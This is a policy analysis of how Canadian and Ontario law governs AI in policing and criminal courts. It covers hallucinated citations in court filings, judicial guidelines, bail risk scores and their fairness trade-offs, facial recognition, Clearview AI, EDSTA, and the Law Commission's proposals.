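In *R. v. Chand* (2025), an Ontario assault case, a defence lawyer used generative AI to help draft legal submissions. The judge, Kenkel, found that at least one of the cited cases was fictitious and that the errors in the other citations were "numerous and substantial". He ordered the lawyer to prepare new submissions without using generative AI, or any legal software that relies on it, for research. Kenkel later spoke warmly about AI's help to people without lawyers.

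His order required the lawyer to avoid parts of the software that most of the profession uses, because standard legal research products such as Westlaw and Lexis+ now include generative AI. It was still a fairly gentle response, because it gave the accused a proper set of arguments instead of punishing him for his lawyer's mistake. Criminal courts rarely order lawyers to pay costs, but judges in civil cases can do so more easily. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a family case, a British Columbia judge ordered a lawyer to pay costs after the lawyer cited two cases that ChatGPT had invented.

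Prosecutors can make the same mistake. In 2025, the district attorney of Nevada County, California, acknowledged that a prosecutor had used AI to prepare a filing that contained a false citation, and the office withdrew the filing. An invented case in a Crown's argument for detention could be worse than one in a defence brief, because a person might stay in jail while someone checks the citation.

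Neubauer and Thompson (2025) noted in *AI at Trial and on Appeal* that some Canadian courts now require parties to disclose their use of AI and verify its output. Disclosure helps judges decide what to check, but it does not correct false citations. As AI becomes part of ordinary word processors and research products, a rule that covers every use will produce a disclosure in almost every case, and judges may stop paying attention to it. Requiring parties to check every source, whether or not AI found it, seems more useful.

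### The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, released updated guidelines on courts' use of AI on 20 October 2026, two days before the Commission's final report. The first edition, *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), opened with a rule against delegating judicial decisions and mainly aimed to make judges aware of the risks. The second edition encourages judges to use AI when this supports the administration of justice and is consistent with judicial principles. An appendix sorts example uses into appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The council also published separate guidance on digital evidence that a party may have faked.

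The new guidelines do not usually require judges to disclose their own use of AI, just as judges do not disclose help from law clerks or a spell checker. But courts must be open about which tools they use and be ready to explain how they evaluated, approved and secured them. Tom Macintosh Zheng, whose organisation tracks invented citations in Canadian cases, welcomed the change of emphasis and asked why the benefits of AI should go only to Bay Street, the home of Toronto's big law firms.

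The comparison with a law clerk works well for routine help. Parties do not see a clerk's memo either, and they can appeal if the judge's reasons are wrong. The comparison is less convincing for a summary of evidence. A judge can ask a clerk why a passage is missing and expect an answer based on what the clerk read, while a chatbot's answer may have little to do with the real reason. If the judge's reasons do not reveal the omission, the accused has nothing obvious to appeal.

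A week after the release, *Summarize This?* (Salyzyn, 2026) credited the council with thoughtful work and examined how its guidelines treat summaries. Quebec's courts had issued their own guidelines in September, which permit judges to use AI for a "strictly descriptive" summary of testimony, Mach reported. The Quebec guidelines do not let AI replace a judge's reasoning, deliberation or assessment of evidence, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

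These two rules are hard to separate. Shortening four hours of testimony to one page requires deciding what matters, which is part of assessing evidence. Quebec's Superior Court seems to have recognised the problem, since it limited its pilot chatbots' ability to summarise to prevent hallucinations. A judge who heard the witness runs little risk in using a summary to find a passage in the transcript, but one who relies on the summary instead of the transcript is relying on the software's selection of the evidence. Guidelines could distinguish these uses by requiring judges to read the original of anything that affects the outcome.

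The council's guidelines also have limited reach in criminal cases. The province appoints the judges of the Ontario Court of Justice, where most criminal cases stay, so the council does not oversee them. Those judges can choose to follow the guidelines, as many courts did with the first edition. Martin Felsky, who co-wrote that edition, has described such documents as more educational and aspirational than enforceable. Courts also guard their independence, which limits how far a legislature could direct judges' work.

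### Risk scores for bail and sentencing

According to the Blavatnik School of Government, no use of predictive AI in Canadian bail or sentencing decisions had been reported as of June 2026. D'Andrea and Christian (2025), in *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism*, also found none in use but expected courts to face such tools eventually. Ontario already has simpler scoring methods. For example, police use ODARA, a 13-question checklist, to estimate whether a man who has assaulted his partner will do so again, and Crowns have used its scores at bail hearings. A person fills it in and adds up the points, so it isn't AI, but it raises some of the same questions.

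Developers build a risk assessment tool from records that show which people missed court or were arrested again after a court released them. They look for facts that were more common among those people and give each fact a weight. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American bail tool, uses nine facts, including the person's age, pending charges, past convictions and earlier failures to appear. It produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest.

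Officials then decide what each score means. They may set a cut-off above which a person counts as "high risk", or use a grid that turns the two scores into a recommendation, such as release with weekly reporting. Court staff give the result to the judge before the bail hearing. At sentencing, it may appear in a report on the offender's background. The cut-off is a policy choice about how much risk to accept, but the judge may see only the label. If "high risk" means a 35% chance of a new arrest, most people with that label would not be arrested again.

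The case for these tools is that judges already make such predictions, often in a few minutes and without ever learning how accurate they were. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated from New York City records that the city could jail up to 42% fewer people before trial, without any increase in crime, if an algorithm chose whom to detain.

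Risk tools have had smaller effects in real courts than in simulations. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consult one in bail decisions. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. A simulation assumes that judges follow the algorithm, but Kentucky's judges were free to reject its recommendations. Forcing them to follow it would remove the individual judgment that the law requires.

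D'Andrea and Christian described several legal obstacles in Canada. Bail and sentencing decisions have to fit the individual, but a score describes how a group of similar people behaved. The defence cannot cross-examine software, and the company that makes it may refuse to reveal how it works. They also questioned whether the Crown could disclose an algorithm's workings in time for a bail hearing. A simple tool with published weights, like the Public Safety Assessment, avoids much of the secrecy problem but still faces the other obstacles.

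### Why an equally accurate score can treat two groups differently

A tool is calibrated if its scores mean the same thing for different groups. Among people it labels high risk, for example, the same share should reoffend whether they are Black or white. A calibrated tool can still wrongly label many more people in one group than in another, so calibration alone may not be enough to make it fair.

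In this example, with invented numbers, a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. The share who reoffend, called the base rate, is 40% in Group A and 30% in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 300 |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 700 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 250 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 500 | 750 |
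| Low-risk people who reoffend | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| People wrongly labelled high risk | 200 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 600 = 33% | 100 ÷ 700 = 14% |

The labels mean exactly the same thing in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labelled high risk in Group A as in Group B. The tool also misses half of those who reoffend in Group B but only a quarter in Group A.

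Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, set out the equation behind this result. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk. Then:

False positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

For Group A, this gives 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 33%. If two groups have the same *v* but different base rates, their false positive rates can match only if the tool misses a different share of reoffenders in each group. The one exception is a tool that never wrongly labels anyone high risk. Better data can reduce errors, but it cannot remove this conflict while the tool remains imperfect and the base rates differ.

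The best-known dispute about such software concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida, and found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a higher-risk label to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones. COMPAS's developer replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups, which could be true even if ProPublica's finding was correct.

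Officials could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Group A. Two people with the same estimated risk would then get different labels because of their group, which many people would also call unfair. Legislators and judges have to decide which kind of unfairness is worse. For bail, there is a good argument for giving most weight to false positives, because someone the tool wrongly labels high-risk may be detained before trial.

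The base rates may also be wrong. Tools usually count new arrests or convictions, which partly depend on where police patrol, as in predictive policing. A tool can therefore be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still exaggerate one group's risk of committing crimes.

### Two court decisions on risk scores

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment program, that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the program's maker kept its method secret, the scores described groups rather than him,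 and the program took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must also warn, among other things, that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The court noted that Loomis could check the accuracy of his own answers and records, but he could not see how COMPAS had weighed them.

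The warnings are a weak safeguard because they call for caution but give judges no way to work out how wrong a particular score might be. It is also unclear what a judge should do with a risk score that may not be used to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The ruling is not binding in Canada, and the court did not find that COMPAS was accurate.

The Supreme Court of Canada dealt with a related problem in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used to assess him. He argued that nobody had shown the tools worked for Indigenous people. The prison service had known about this concern since 2000 but had not researched whether it was valid.

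A majority of the Court ruled in his favour under the federal corrections statute, which requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. The prison service had breached that duty by relying on the tools without checking them. The Court rejected his Charter claims because the evidence did not establish the violations. It did not ban the tools or find that they gave wrong results for Indigenous prisoners.

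*Ewert* is a more useful model for Ontario than *Loomis* because it made the institution responsible for testing its tools, while *Loomis* mostly relied on judges to be cautious. But its direct effect is narrow, because the duty comes from a statute on federal prisons and parole that does not govern bail hearings or sentencing. The tools in *Ewert* were also not AI; trained staff had scored them by hand.

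An AI sentencing tool could also conflict with Canadian law on sentencing Indigenous offenders. The Criminal Code requires judges to pay particular attention to these offenders' circumstances, which since *R. v. Gladue* in 1999 have included the effects of poverty, family breakdown and discrimination. Such circumstances can make an offender less blameworthy and support a sentence outside prison. Many risk tools treat unemployment, unstable housing or a troubled family as signs of danger, so they could assign a higher risk score because of the same history that could justify a lighter sentence.

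## What law governs these uses now?

Canada has no statute specifically on AI in policing or criminal courts, so most of the law that applies is general law on searches, privacy and discrimination. In its executive summary, which So quoted, the Commission made the broader claim that "no Canadian government has enacted laws or regulations governing the use of AI" by police or criminal courts.

Canada has no law designed specifically for AI in criminal justice, but some laws on automated systems do apply to police. Alberta's Protection of Privacy Act, in force since June 2025, generally requires public bodies, including police services, to notify people when they put personal information into an automated system that makes decisions, recommendations or predictions. In Quebec, an organisation must notify the privacy regulator at least 60 days before it starts using a database of biometric data,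 such as face templates. Neither rule sets a minimum accuracy or limits what a detective may do with a list of possible matches. It is therefore safer to say, as the Law Commission of Ontario does on its project page, that Canada lacks a "comprehensive legal framework" for AI in criminal justice.

### What the Charter can do

The Charter binds police and prosecutors whatever software they use, but it does not bind the company that sells the software. Section 8 protects people against unreasonable searches. A court first decides whether police intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. If they did so without a warrant, the Crown must show that a reasonable law authorised the search and that police carried it out reasonably.

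It is unclear how this applies to facial recognition. Police can argue that they took mugshots lawfully under the federal Identification of Criminals Act, which lets them photograph and fingerprint people charged with more serious offences. But the Act does not mention converting the photographs into templates and searching them in every later investigation. For live scanning, police can argue that anyone may look at a face in the street. In *R. v. Jarvis* (2019), however, the Supreme Court held that people can keep some privacy even where others can see them. A defence lawyer could build on that reasoning, although the case concerned a teacher who secretly filmed students, not police powers.

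The best argument for relying on general law is that courts can adapt section 8 to new technology without a new statute. In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a judge's permission to obtain an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. But the investigation in that case began in 2017. If a ruling on live facial recognition took as long, police could scan millions of faces before they learned whether they were allowed to.

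Section 8 also does little for people whom police scan but never charge. They may not know about the search, and they have no trial at which to contest it. Even an accused person who proves a breach may gain nothing, because a judge excludes the evidence only if admitting it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute. In the Issue Paper on oversight, McPhail and colleagues added that litigation is expensive, that many precedents are narrow and that criminal courts are reluctant to set policy for a whole system.

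Section 7 requires the state to follow the principles of fundamental justice when it takes away someone's liberty. It supports the accused's right to disclosure and to a fair hearing, so it would be relevant if a secret score affected bail. The closest Supreme Court precedent is *May v. Ferndale Institution* (2005), a prison case. Federal officials had used a computerised rating tool to help move inmates to higher security, but withheld the matrix that showed how it calculated the scores. The Court held the transfers unlawful. Its decision relied on federal corrections law and the duty of fairness, so it does not directly govern bail hearings, but it supports the argument that people need to see how a score works to challenge it.

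Section 15 guarantees equality. In *Fraser v. Canada* (2020), the Supreme Court confirmed that a neutral-looking rule can breach this guarantee through its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A facial recognition system that wrongly flags Black people more often than others could breach it in this way. The claimant still needs evidence of the unequal effect, usually data that only police hold. Jeffrey Ewert's equality claim about prison risk tools failed for lack of evidence of unequal effect. In *R. v. Sharma* (2022), a majority of the Court stressed that claimants must also prove that the law they challenge created or contributed to the disadvantage.

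### Privacy law and its exceptions for police

Police forces in Ontario fall under different privacy statutes. One Ontario statute covers municipal bodies, including local police, and another covers provincial bodies, including the OPP. The federal Privacy Act covers the RCMP, and a separate federal statute covers most companies that sell software in Ontario.

Ontario's two privacy statutes let public bodies collect personal information in only a few circumstances, but one of these is when the information will be used for law enforcement, which gives police wide discretion to collect it. Public bodies must also take reasonable steps to ensure that personal information is accurate before they use it, but both statutes exempt information collected for law enforcement. Ewert won his case because the duty of accuracy in federal corrections law had no such exception, so an Ontarian whom police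 misidentified could not make the same argument under Ontario's statutes.

The provincial privacy commissioner can investigate police and order them to stop collecting information unlawfully and to destroy what they collected. This power protects personal information but was not designed to test software, so a facial recognition system could comply with every rule on storage and access and still produce bad matches.

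### What happened with Clearview AI

Clearview AI had built its search service from more than three billion images on websites and social media. Toronto officers began trying it in October 2019. Their chief ordered them to stop in February 2020, after learning that they were using it. CBC News later reported that they had used it in 84 investigations.

In February 2021, the federal privacy commissioner and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta reported on their joint investigation of Clearview AI. They found that the company had collected Canadians' images without consent and for an inappropriate purpose, and called the practice mass surveillance. Clearview had left the Canadian market in July 2020, during the investigation, but it rejected the findings and would not commit to deleting the images.

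The three provincial regulators issued binding orders against Clearview in December 2021, which the federal commissioner had no power to do. Clearview challenged British Columbia's order in court, and the province's Supreme Court upheld it in December 2024, nearly five years after Toronto police had stopped using the service. No Canadian regulator fined the company. Ontario's commissioner did not take part in the case against Clearview because the province has no general privacy statute for private businesses.

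The federal commissioner investigated the RCMP separately and reported in June 2021 that the force had broken the Privacy Act. The commissioner reasoned that police may not collect personal information from a company that gathered it unlawfully. The RCMP at first told the commissioner's office it was not using Clearview, and it could not properly account for most of its searches. It disputed having a duty to check whether a supplier had obeyed the law, but agreed to improve its procedures and set up a national programme to review new technology before officers use it.

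The regulators' work led Clearview to leave Canada and the RCMP to change how it approves new tools. But they began investigating only after journalists had exposed the company, and by then officers had already run their searches. Their findings did not lead to any criminal case being reopened or any accused person being told that police had used the service to find them.

### Human rights codes

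Ontario's Human Rights Code prohibits discrimination in services, and the province's human rights tribunal treats policing as a service. Neither the Code nor section 15 of the Charter requires proof of intent to discriminate. The tribunal can award compensation and order police to change a practice. The Code overrides most other Ontario statutes that conflict with it.

A Black woman whom police stop because of a false match can complain to the tribunal, normally within a year, but she needs to know that software was involved and to connect the error with her race. One false match is poor evidence of a pattern, and the police hold the search records that could show one. The Ontario Human Rights Commission can look for patterns, as it did in a long inquiry into racial discrimination by Toronto police, but it cannot force a police service to adopt its recommendations. The tribunal cannot overturn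 a judge's bail decision, even one that relied on a biased score.

### EDSTA, a statute that still needs regulations

EDSTA began as part of Bill 194, which the Ontario government introduced in May 2024. The bill received Royal Assent, the last step in making it law, on 25 November that year. It also amended the provincial privacy statute, according to the Government of Ontario's *Ontario Gazette Volume 157 Issue 49* (2024). *Ontario's Public Sector Cyber Security Legislation Receives Royal Assent* (2024), a bulletin from the Canadian law firm Fasken, described the result as "significant new obligations" on privacy, cyber security and AI, but the AI obligations have not yet taken effect.

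Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This would cover facial recognition, predictive policing and Microsoft Copilot. Under the Act, using AI includes using a publicly available tool or one that an outside company developed, so an officer's use of a free chatbot at work would not be exempt just because the tool is public.

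Section 5 contains the main duties. A public body to which it applies must:

- give the public information about its use of AI
- set up an accountability framework, which can include assigning responsibilities and keeping records
- take steps to manage the risks
- follow any requirements in the regulations, and avoid any use they prohibit

Section 6 adds duties to disclose information when using AI and to have a person oversee the use. These rules would be useful for police, but both sections apply only to public bodies that the provincial cabinet names in a regulation, and only in circumstances that a regulation describes. The cabinet also decides what information a body must publish, which steps it must take and which uses to ban. Until the cabinet makes these regulations, neither section imposes any duties.

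All of these provisions are in force. The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 into effect on 29 January 2025. The first regulations took effect on 1 July 2026. The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* guidance page lists two regulations. One sets cyber security rules for hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies. The other requires school boards to notify parents and students when they share a student's digital information with outside software. Neither regulates AI or covers police or courts. In September 2026, the OECD policy database entry *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026) still described the AI part of the Act as a definition and a set of powers to make regulations.

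The cabinet could apply EDSTA to police without a new statute. The Act covers institutions under Ontario's two privacy statutes. The municipal statute names police service boards, the civilian bodies that govern local police, and the provincial statute covers ministries, including those responsible for the OPP, Crown prosecutors and court staff. Neither names the courts, so the Act probably does not apply to judges. McPhail and colleagues criticised Bill 194 for leaving the position of police, courts and tribunals unclear.

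Even with regulations, EDSTA would be hard to enforce. It contains no fines or offences and no way for the public to complain. Under section 13, a failure to comply does not affect the validity of a decision, and under section 12, the Act does not create a duty of care on which a person could sue. If EDSTA conflicts with another statute or regulation, the other prevails. An accused person could still argue that police had breached the Charter, but would gain little from proving only that they had breached EDSTA.

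### The Commission's warning in 2024

The Commission saw many of these problems while Bill 194 was before the legislature. It asked the government to amend the bill to cover AI in the criminal justice system, including its use by police services, courts and tribunals. Otherwise, it warned, these bodies could adopt predictive policing, facial recognition or automated bail assessments without meeting the bill's accountability requirements (Burns, 2024, *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says*).

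The submission also asked that the bill's aims include human rights and fair procedure, alongside privacy, and that the statute include the province's own principles on trustworthy AI. Ryan Fritsch, the Commission's counsel, told Burns that he was not very worried about AI in a spell checker but was worried about AI deciding who gets bail. He objected to leaving the details to regulations because the cabinet can approve them without a debate or vote in the legislature.

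A ministry spokesperson said the province would review all feedback thoroughly. The bill passed six months after it was introduced. The resulting Act does not mention police or courts, and its sections on AI do not mention human rights or fair procedure. The Commission did not get the main changes it had asked for, and in its final report it again asks for legislation on AI in criminal justice.

There is a reasonable case for using regulations, because AI changes quickly and a cabinet can update regulations faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But this speed helps little if the cabinet does not use it, and the government had made no AI regulation in the first eighteen months after the Act came into force.

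The other half of Bill 194 amended the provincial privacy statute. Since July 2025, ministries and other provincial bodies have had to assess privacy risks before they collect personal information. The bill did not make the same change to the municipal statute, so the new duty applies to the OPP but not to local police services such as those in Toronto, Peel or Ottawa.

Ontario's Responsible Use of AI Directive sets requirements for ministries and provincial agencies. It probably covers Crown prosecutors and court staff who work for the Ministry of the Attorney General. Municipal police can adopt its principles but do not have to follow it.

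### Rules that police write for themselves

Police boards and services have filled some of the gap with their own policies. The best-known example in Ontario is the Toronto police board's 2022 policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology*. It sorts AI tools into five levels of risk, from minimal to extreme, and bars police from adopting extreme-risk tools, such as those for mass surveillance. The chief needs the board's approval before buying or using a high- or moderate-risk tool, and must report on its effects afterwards.

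This policy is much more specific than anything in EDSTA, and it shows that a police board can regulate AI without waiting for the province. But it covers only one city, and the board that adopted it can change it. The board can hold the chief to account, but provincial law bars it from directing particular investigations. Someone arrested after police breach the policy cannot sue on the policy alone, though a lawyer might use the breach to support a Charter argument.

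Boards also depend on the police service to tell them what technology it uses. When Toronto officers tried Clearview in 2019, even their chief did not know at first. Under a policy that requires approval before purchase, officers can still start a free trial without approval unless the service also controls what they install or open in a browser.

Privacy commissioners have published more detailed advice. In 2022, the federal, provincial and territorial commissioners issued joint guidance on facial recognition, which tells police to confirm their legal authority, use the technology only where it is necessary and proportionate, and test its accuracy. The commissioners also asked legislators to define when police may use facial recognition and to ban some uses. Ontario's commissioner followed in 2024 with guidelines on searching mugshot databases. Police do not have to follow this advice, but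 they have good reason to, because the same commissioners investigate breaches of the privacy statutes and the advice gives a fair idea of what they would look for.

Fritsch told CBA National Magazine that models of self-governance exist but that Canada needs more comprehensive and coherent policies. Local rules vary, so a person's protection depends partly on which police service is watching. Halton police have ruled out live surveillance, while Edmonton police have tested facial recognition on body cameras.

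### The federal government's position

Parliament came closest to a general AI law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, including harm and biased output. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation*, many critics objected to the act's vague scope and to a consultation that excluded people. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

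The bill would not have solved the problem that the Commission describes. It exempted federal institutions such as the RCMP, and McPhail and colleagues criticised it for providing no oversight of AI use by government and law enforcement. It might still have led to better-tested products for police. In late 2023, the responsible minister proposed treating AI that assists police officers or courts as high-impact, which would have put duties on the companies that supply it.

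The federal government took up AI again in June 2026 with a national strategy, *AI for All*, and Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill would restrict access to social media for people under 16 and require companies that offer chatbots to act responsibly. *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026) reports that two safety advocates welcomed the bill, though one said its effect would depend on the details. The bill deals with online services and does not address how police use facial recognition or how courts use risk scores.

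In a June 2026 interim report, the Senate of Canada's social affairs committee urged the government to create a comprehensive legal framework for AI, with testing before deployment and an independent regulator to enforce it. It also wanted the framework to modernise the Privacy Act, a change that would affect the RCMP. The Senate's human rights committee studied AI between February and May 2026, focusing on jobs, education and public services. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, it raised concerns about algorithmic discrimination and the lack of meaningful ways to hold anyone accountable. Those concerns also apply to police. Neither committee can make the government act.

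Parliament could use its power over criminal procedure to set rules for every police force in the country, as it has for wiretaps since the 1970s. The Criminal Code generally requires police to get a judge's authorisation before secretly intercepting a private conversation, and requires governments to publish annual reports on how often police do so. Similar rules could govern live facial recognition.

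## What framework and legislation does the Commission want Ontario to adopt?

The Commission wants one AI framework for Ontario's whole criminal justice system and a statute that makes the framework's main requirements binding. Recommendations 1 to 3 cover the framework, and recommendations 4 to 9 cover the legislation.

The framework would give legal and policy guidance to governments, police, courts, Crowns, defence counsel and legal aid. According to So, its key elements would include:

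- mandatory public disclosure of the use of AI systems in criminal justice
- a dedicated impact assessment, which is a structured review of a system's likely effects on rights, safety and fairness
- continuous auditing and evaluation
- guarantees for judicial independence

A 2025 British government report on AI in policing made similar recommendations, including data audits, more openness and more human oversight, according to CBA National Magazine.

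A disclosure rule would probably make the first visible difference, because the public knows little about how police use AI. It could require the OPP, which keeps its use of Gotham confidential, to state the software's general purpose without revealing anything about a particular investigation.

Continuous auditing matters because systems change after approval. A vendor may replace the algorithm, or a police service may lower the threshold for a facial recognition match to get more leads. An assessment done before launch would then describe a system that police no longer use.

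The six groups in the framework could not all have the same duties. Police and Crown prosecutors act for the state, so the public has a strong claim to know what software they use. Defence lawyers act for individual clients and owe them confidentiality. If they had to publish how they used AI in each case, they might reveal their strategy to the prosecution.

### Amending EDSTA or passing a companion law

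The Commission would accept either an amendment to EDSTA or a complementary law.

Amending EDSTA would build on a statute that already defines AI broadly and can apply to police boards and ministries. Legislators could add a part on criminal justice that names police services and Crown prosecutors, sets out their duties and starts those duties on a fixed date. They would also need to change the sections that let other laws override EDSTA and those that protect decisions made in breach of it, or the new duties would be hard to enforce.

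A companion law would let drafters start from the needs of a criminal case, give accused people a remedy, and give the officials who inspect police a clear role in checking AI. It would also automatically prevail over EDSTA in a conflict. But it would take more drafting, and police would have to follow another statute alongside those on privacy and policing.

Either option could work, but the content of the law matters more, because an amendment that only added "police" to EDSTA would achieve very little. The cabinet can already apply the Act to police by regulation and has not done so.

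### What the preamble and the list of laws would add

The legislation would reportedly have a preamble that subjects AI systems to a precautionary principle. Systems would also have to comply with six bodies of law. The examples in this table are illustrations, not the Commission's wording.

| Body of law | What it could mean for an AI system |
|---|---|
| The Charter | Police have legal authority for a search before software carries it out |
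| Fair criminal procedure | An accused person can find out that AI contributed to the case and respond to it |
| Privacy law | Police collect and share personal information only for purposes the law allows |
| Human rights law | Police check whether the system makes more errors for some racial groups |
| Criminal common law (rules that judges have developed case by case) | AI output meets the usual tests for expert evidence when a party relies on it at trial |
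| Judicial independence | No ministry or vendor can steer a judge's decision |

Police already have to follow most of these laws, but the list would add to their obligations if the statute made compliance a condition of using the system. Police would then have to show before the launch that they had legal authority and had tested for bias. At present, an accused person usually has to discover a problem and prove it after an arrest.

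The list would do less to ensure that data is accurate. Ontario's privacy statutes contain a law enforcement exemption, so police could comply fully with privacy law and still feed unreliable data into a system. Fixing this would require an explicit duty of accuracy like the one in *Ewert*.

The common law is a difficult item on the list because it gives police powers as well as limiting them. In *Dedman v. The Queen* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada used it to uphold random roadside stops that no statute had authorised. A police service could make a similar argument for scanning faces in a street. The statute could avoid this problem by stating that it gives police no new power to use AI. The Commission also does not want to leave the whole subject to the common law. Fritsch argued in 2024, in Law360's *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment*, that this would cause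 "a lot of problems", partly because a criminal case can depend on a narrow set of technical facts.

A preamble also has limited legal force. Under Ontario's Legislation Act, 2006, it is part of the statute and can help explain the statute's purpose. A judge can therefore use it to interpret an unclear section, but it does not normally create duties of its own. The precautionary principle would affect what police buy only if a section of the statute required someone to apply it.

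### Two readings of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against a serious possible harm before they have proof it will happen. It became prominent in environmental law, notably through the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment and development. The Supreme Court of Canada cited the principle in *114957 Canada Ltée v. Hudson* (2001) when upholding a Quebec town's restrictions on pesticides.

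On a weak reading, police may use a new tool before there is good evidence about its safety, but they cannot refuse to add safeguards just because nobody has yet proved that it causes harm. On a strong reading, they must wait until they or the vendor have shown that the tool is safe enough.

Software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio is a good test because the trial by Adams and colleagues left the software's benefits and harms uncertain.

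Under the weak reading, an Ontario police service could start using the software now, though it might have to keep every original draft, have officers write down their own recollections first, and exclude serious cases. Under the strong reading, it could not put AI drafts into real case files until tests had shown they were accurate enough.

Even under a strong rule, police could collect the necessary evidence by testing the software without relying on it. Officers would write their reports as usual, the software would draft a second version that would not go to the Crown, and reviewers would compare both with the video. Checking the officers' reports is essential because people also leave things out.

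The law would still have to define "accurate enough". Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 300 AI drafts and find no serious errors. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true error rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of drafts:

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

A police service that writes 50,000 reports a year could still have up to about 500 with serious errors. Checking 3,000 drafts without finding one would lower that upper limit to about 50. No test can lower it to zero, so a rule that required proof of complete safety would amount to a ban.

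In October 2025, the AI task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, published principles that came close to the strong reading. Under these principles, agencies should adopt tools "only when they demonstrably improve outcomes or efficiency". This requires evidence of a benefit rather than evidence of safety. Report-writing software could meet this requirement by saving time, even if it made reports slightly worse, though the task force also called for regular checks for bias.

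The Commission's proposed preamble could support either reading, so legislators would have to choose. The weak reading suits tools such as transcription, where someone can catch and correct mistakes before they affect anyone. The strong reading better suits live facial recognition, which scans thousands of people who have no practical way to object. One rule for both would be too strict for transcription or too lax for facial recognition.

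### Would precaution delay useful tools?

The main objection to precaution is that waiting can also cause harm. A family whose child is missing may lose hours while police search video by hand. Waiting can also hurt accused people. In Florida in 2022, a public defender used Clearview AI to find a witness who cleared a man charged over a fatal car crash. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American law professor Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle are incoherent because they would also forbid doing nothing, which can cause serious harm too.

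This is a good argument against considering only the harms of new technology, but it is less persuasive when nobody has shown that the technology helps. Delaying report-writing software by six months does little harm if the software saves no time, whereas the same delay to a tool that reliably finds missing children could be tragic. An assessment should therefore estimate the harm of waiting as well as the risk of going ahead.

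Supporters of regulation reply that clear rules make adoption easier. Edmonton's body-camera trial, with its dispute over the privacy commissioner's approval, gives this some support. If a statute had set out a clear approval step and a deadline for the regulator's decision, both sides would have known what was required and when to expect an answer. Common rules could also spare dozens of Ontario police services from each working out the same legal questions before buying the same product.

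But clear rules help only if police can afford to follow them. A large service such as Toronto's can hire someone to run an assessment, while a small one may drop a useful tool because the paperwork costs more than the software. There is little direct evidence on this from Canada because no province has tried such a statute. The United States may provide some, since 38 states adopted AI legislation in 2025, according to CBA National Magazine, some of it on facial recognition. However, an executive order from President Trump that year called for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy.

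### Why a statute rather than a policy?

A statute would apply to every police service in Ontario, including those that would never write a good policy themselves. Vancouver police, for example, promised policies after the Clearview controversy but had not produced them when Burnaby Now published *AI and criminal justice*.

Police can also ignore the policies they write. *The Washington Post* found 15 American departments that had made arrests without independent evidence, and most of them had broken their own rules by doing so. A statute gives courts and regulators a stronger basis for acting when police disobey, though it does not guarantee that police will comply.

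In Canada, this advantage comes partly from section 8 of the Charter, which requires legal authority for a search. If a statute allowed facial recognition searches only under certain conditions, police who ignored those conditions could lack legal authority for the search, and the accused could ask the judge to exclude the evidence. Breaking an internal policy does not have the same direct effect. The section 8 argument works only if the court accepts that using the software was a search.

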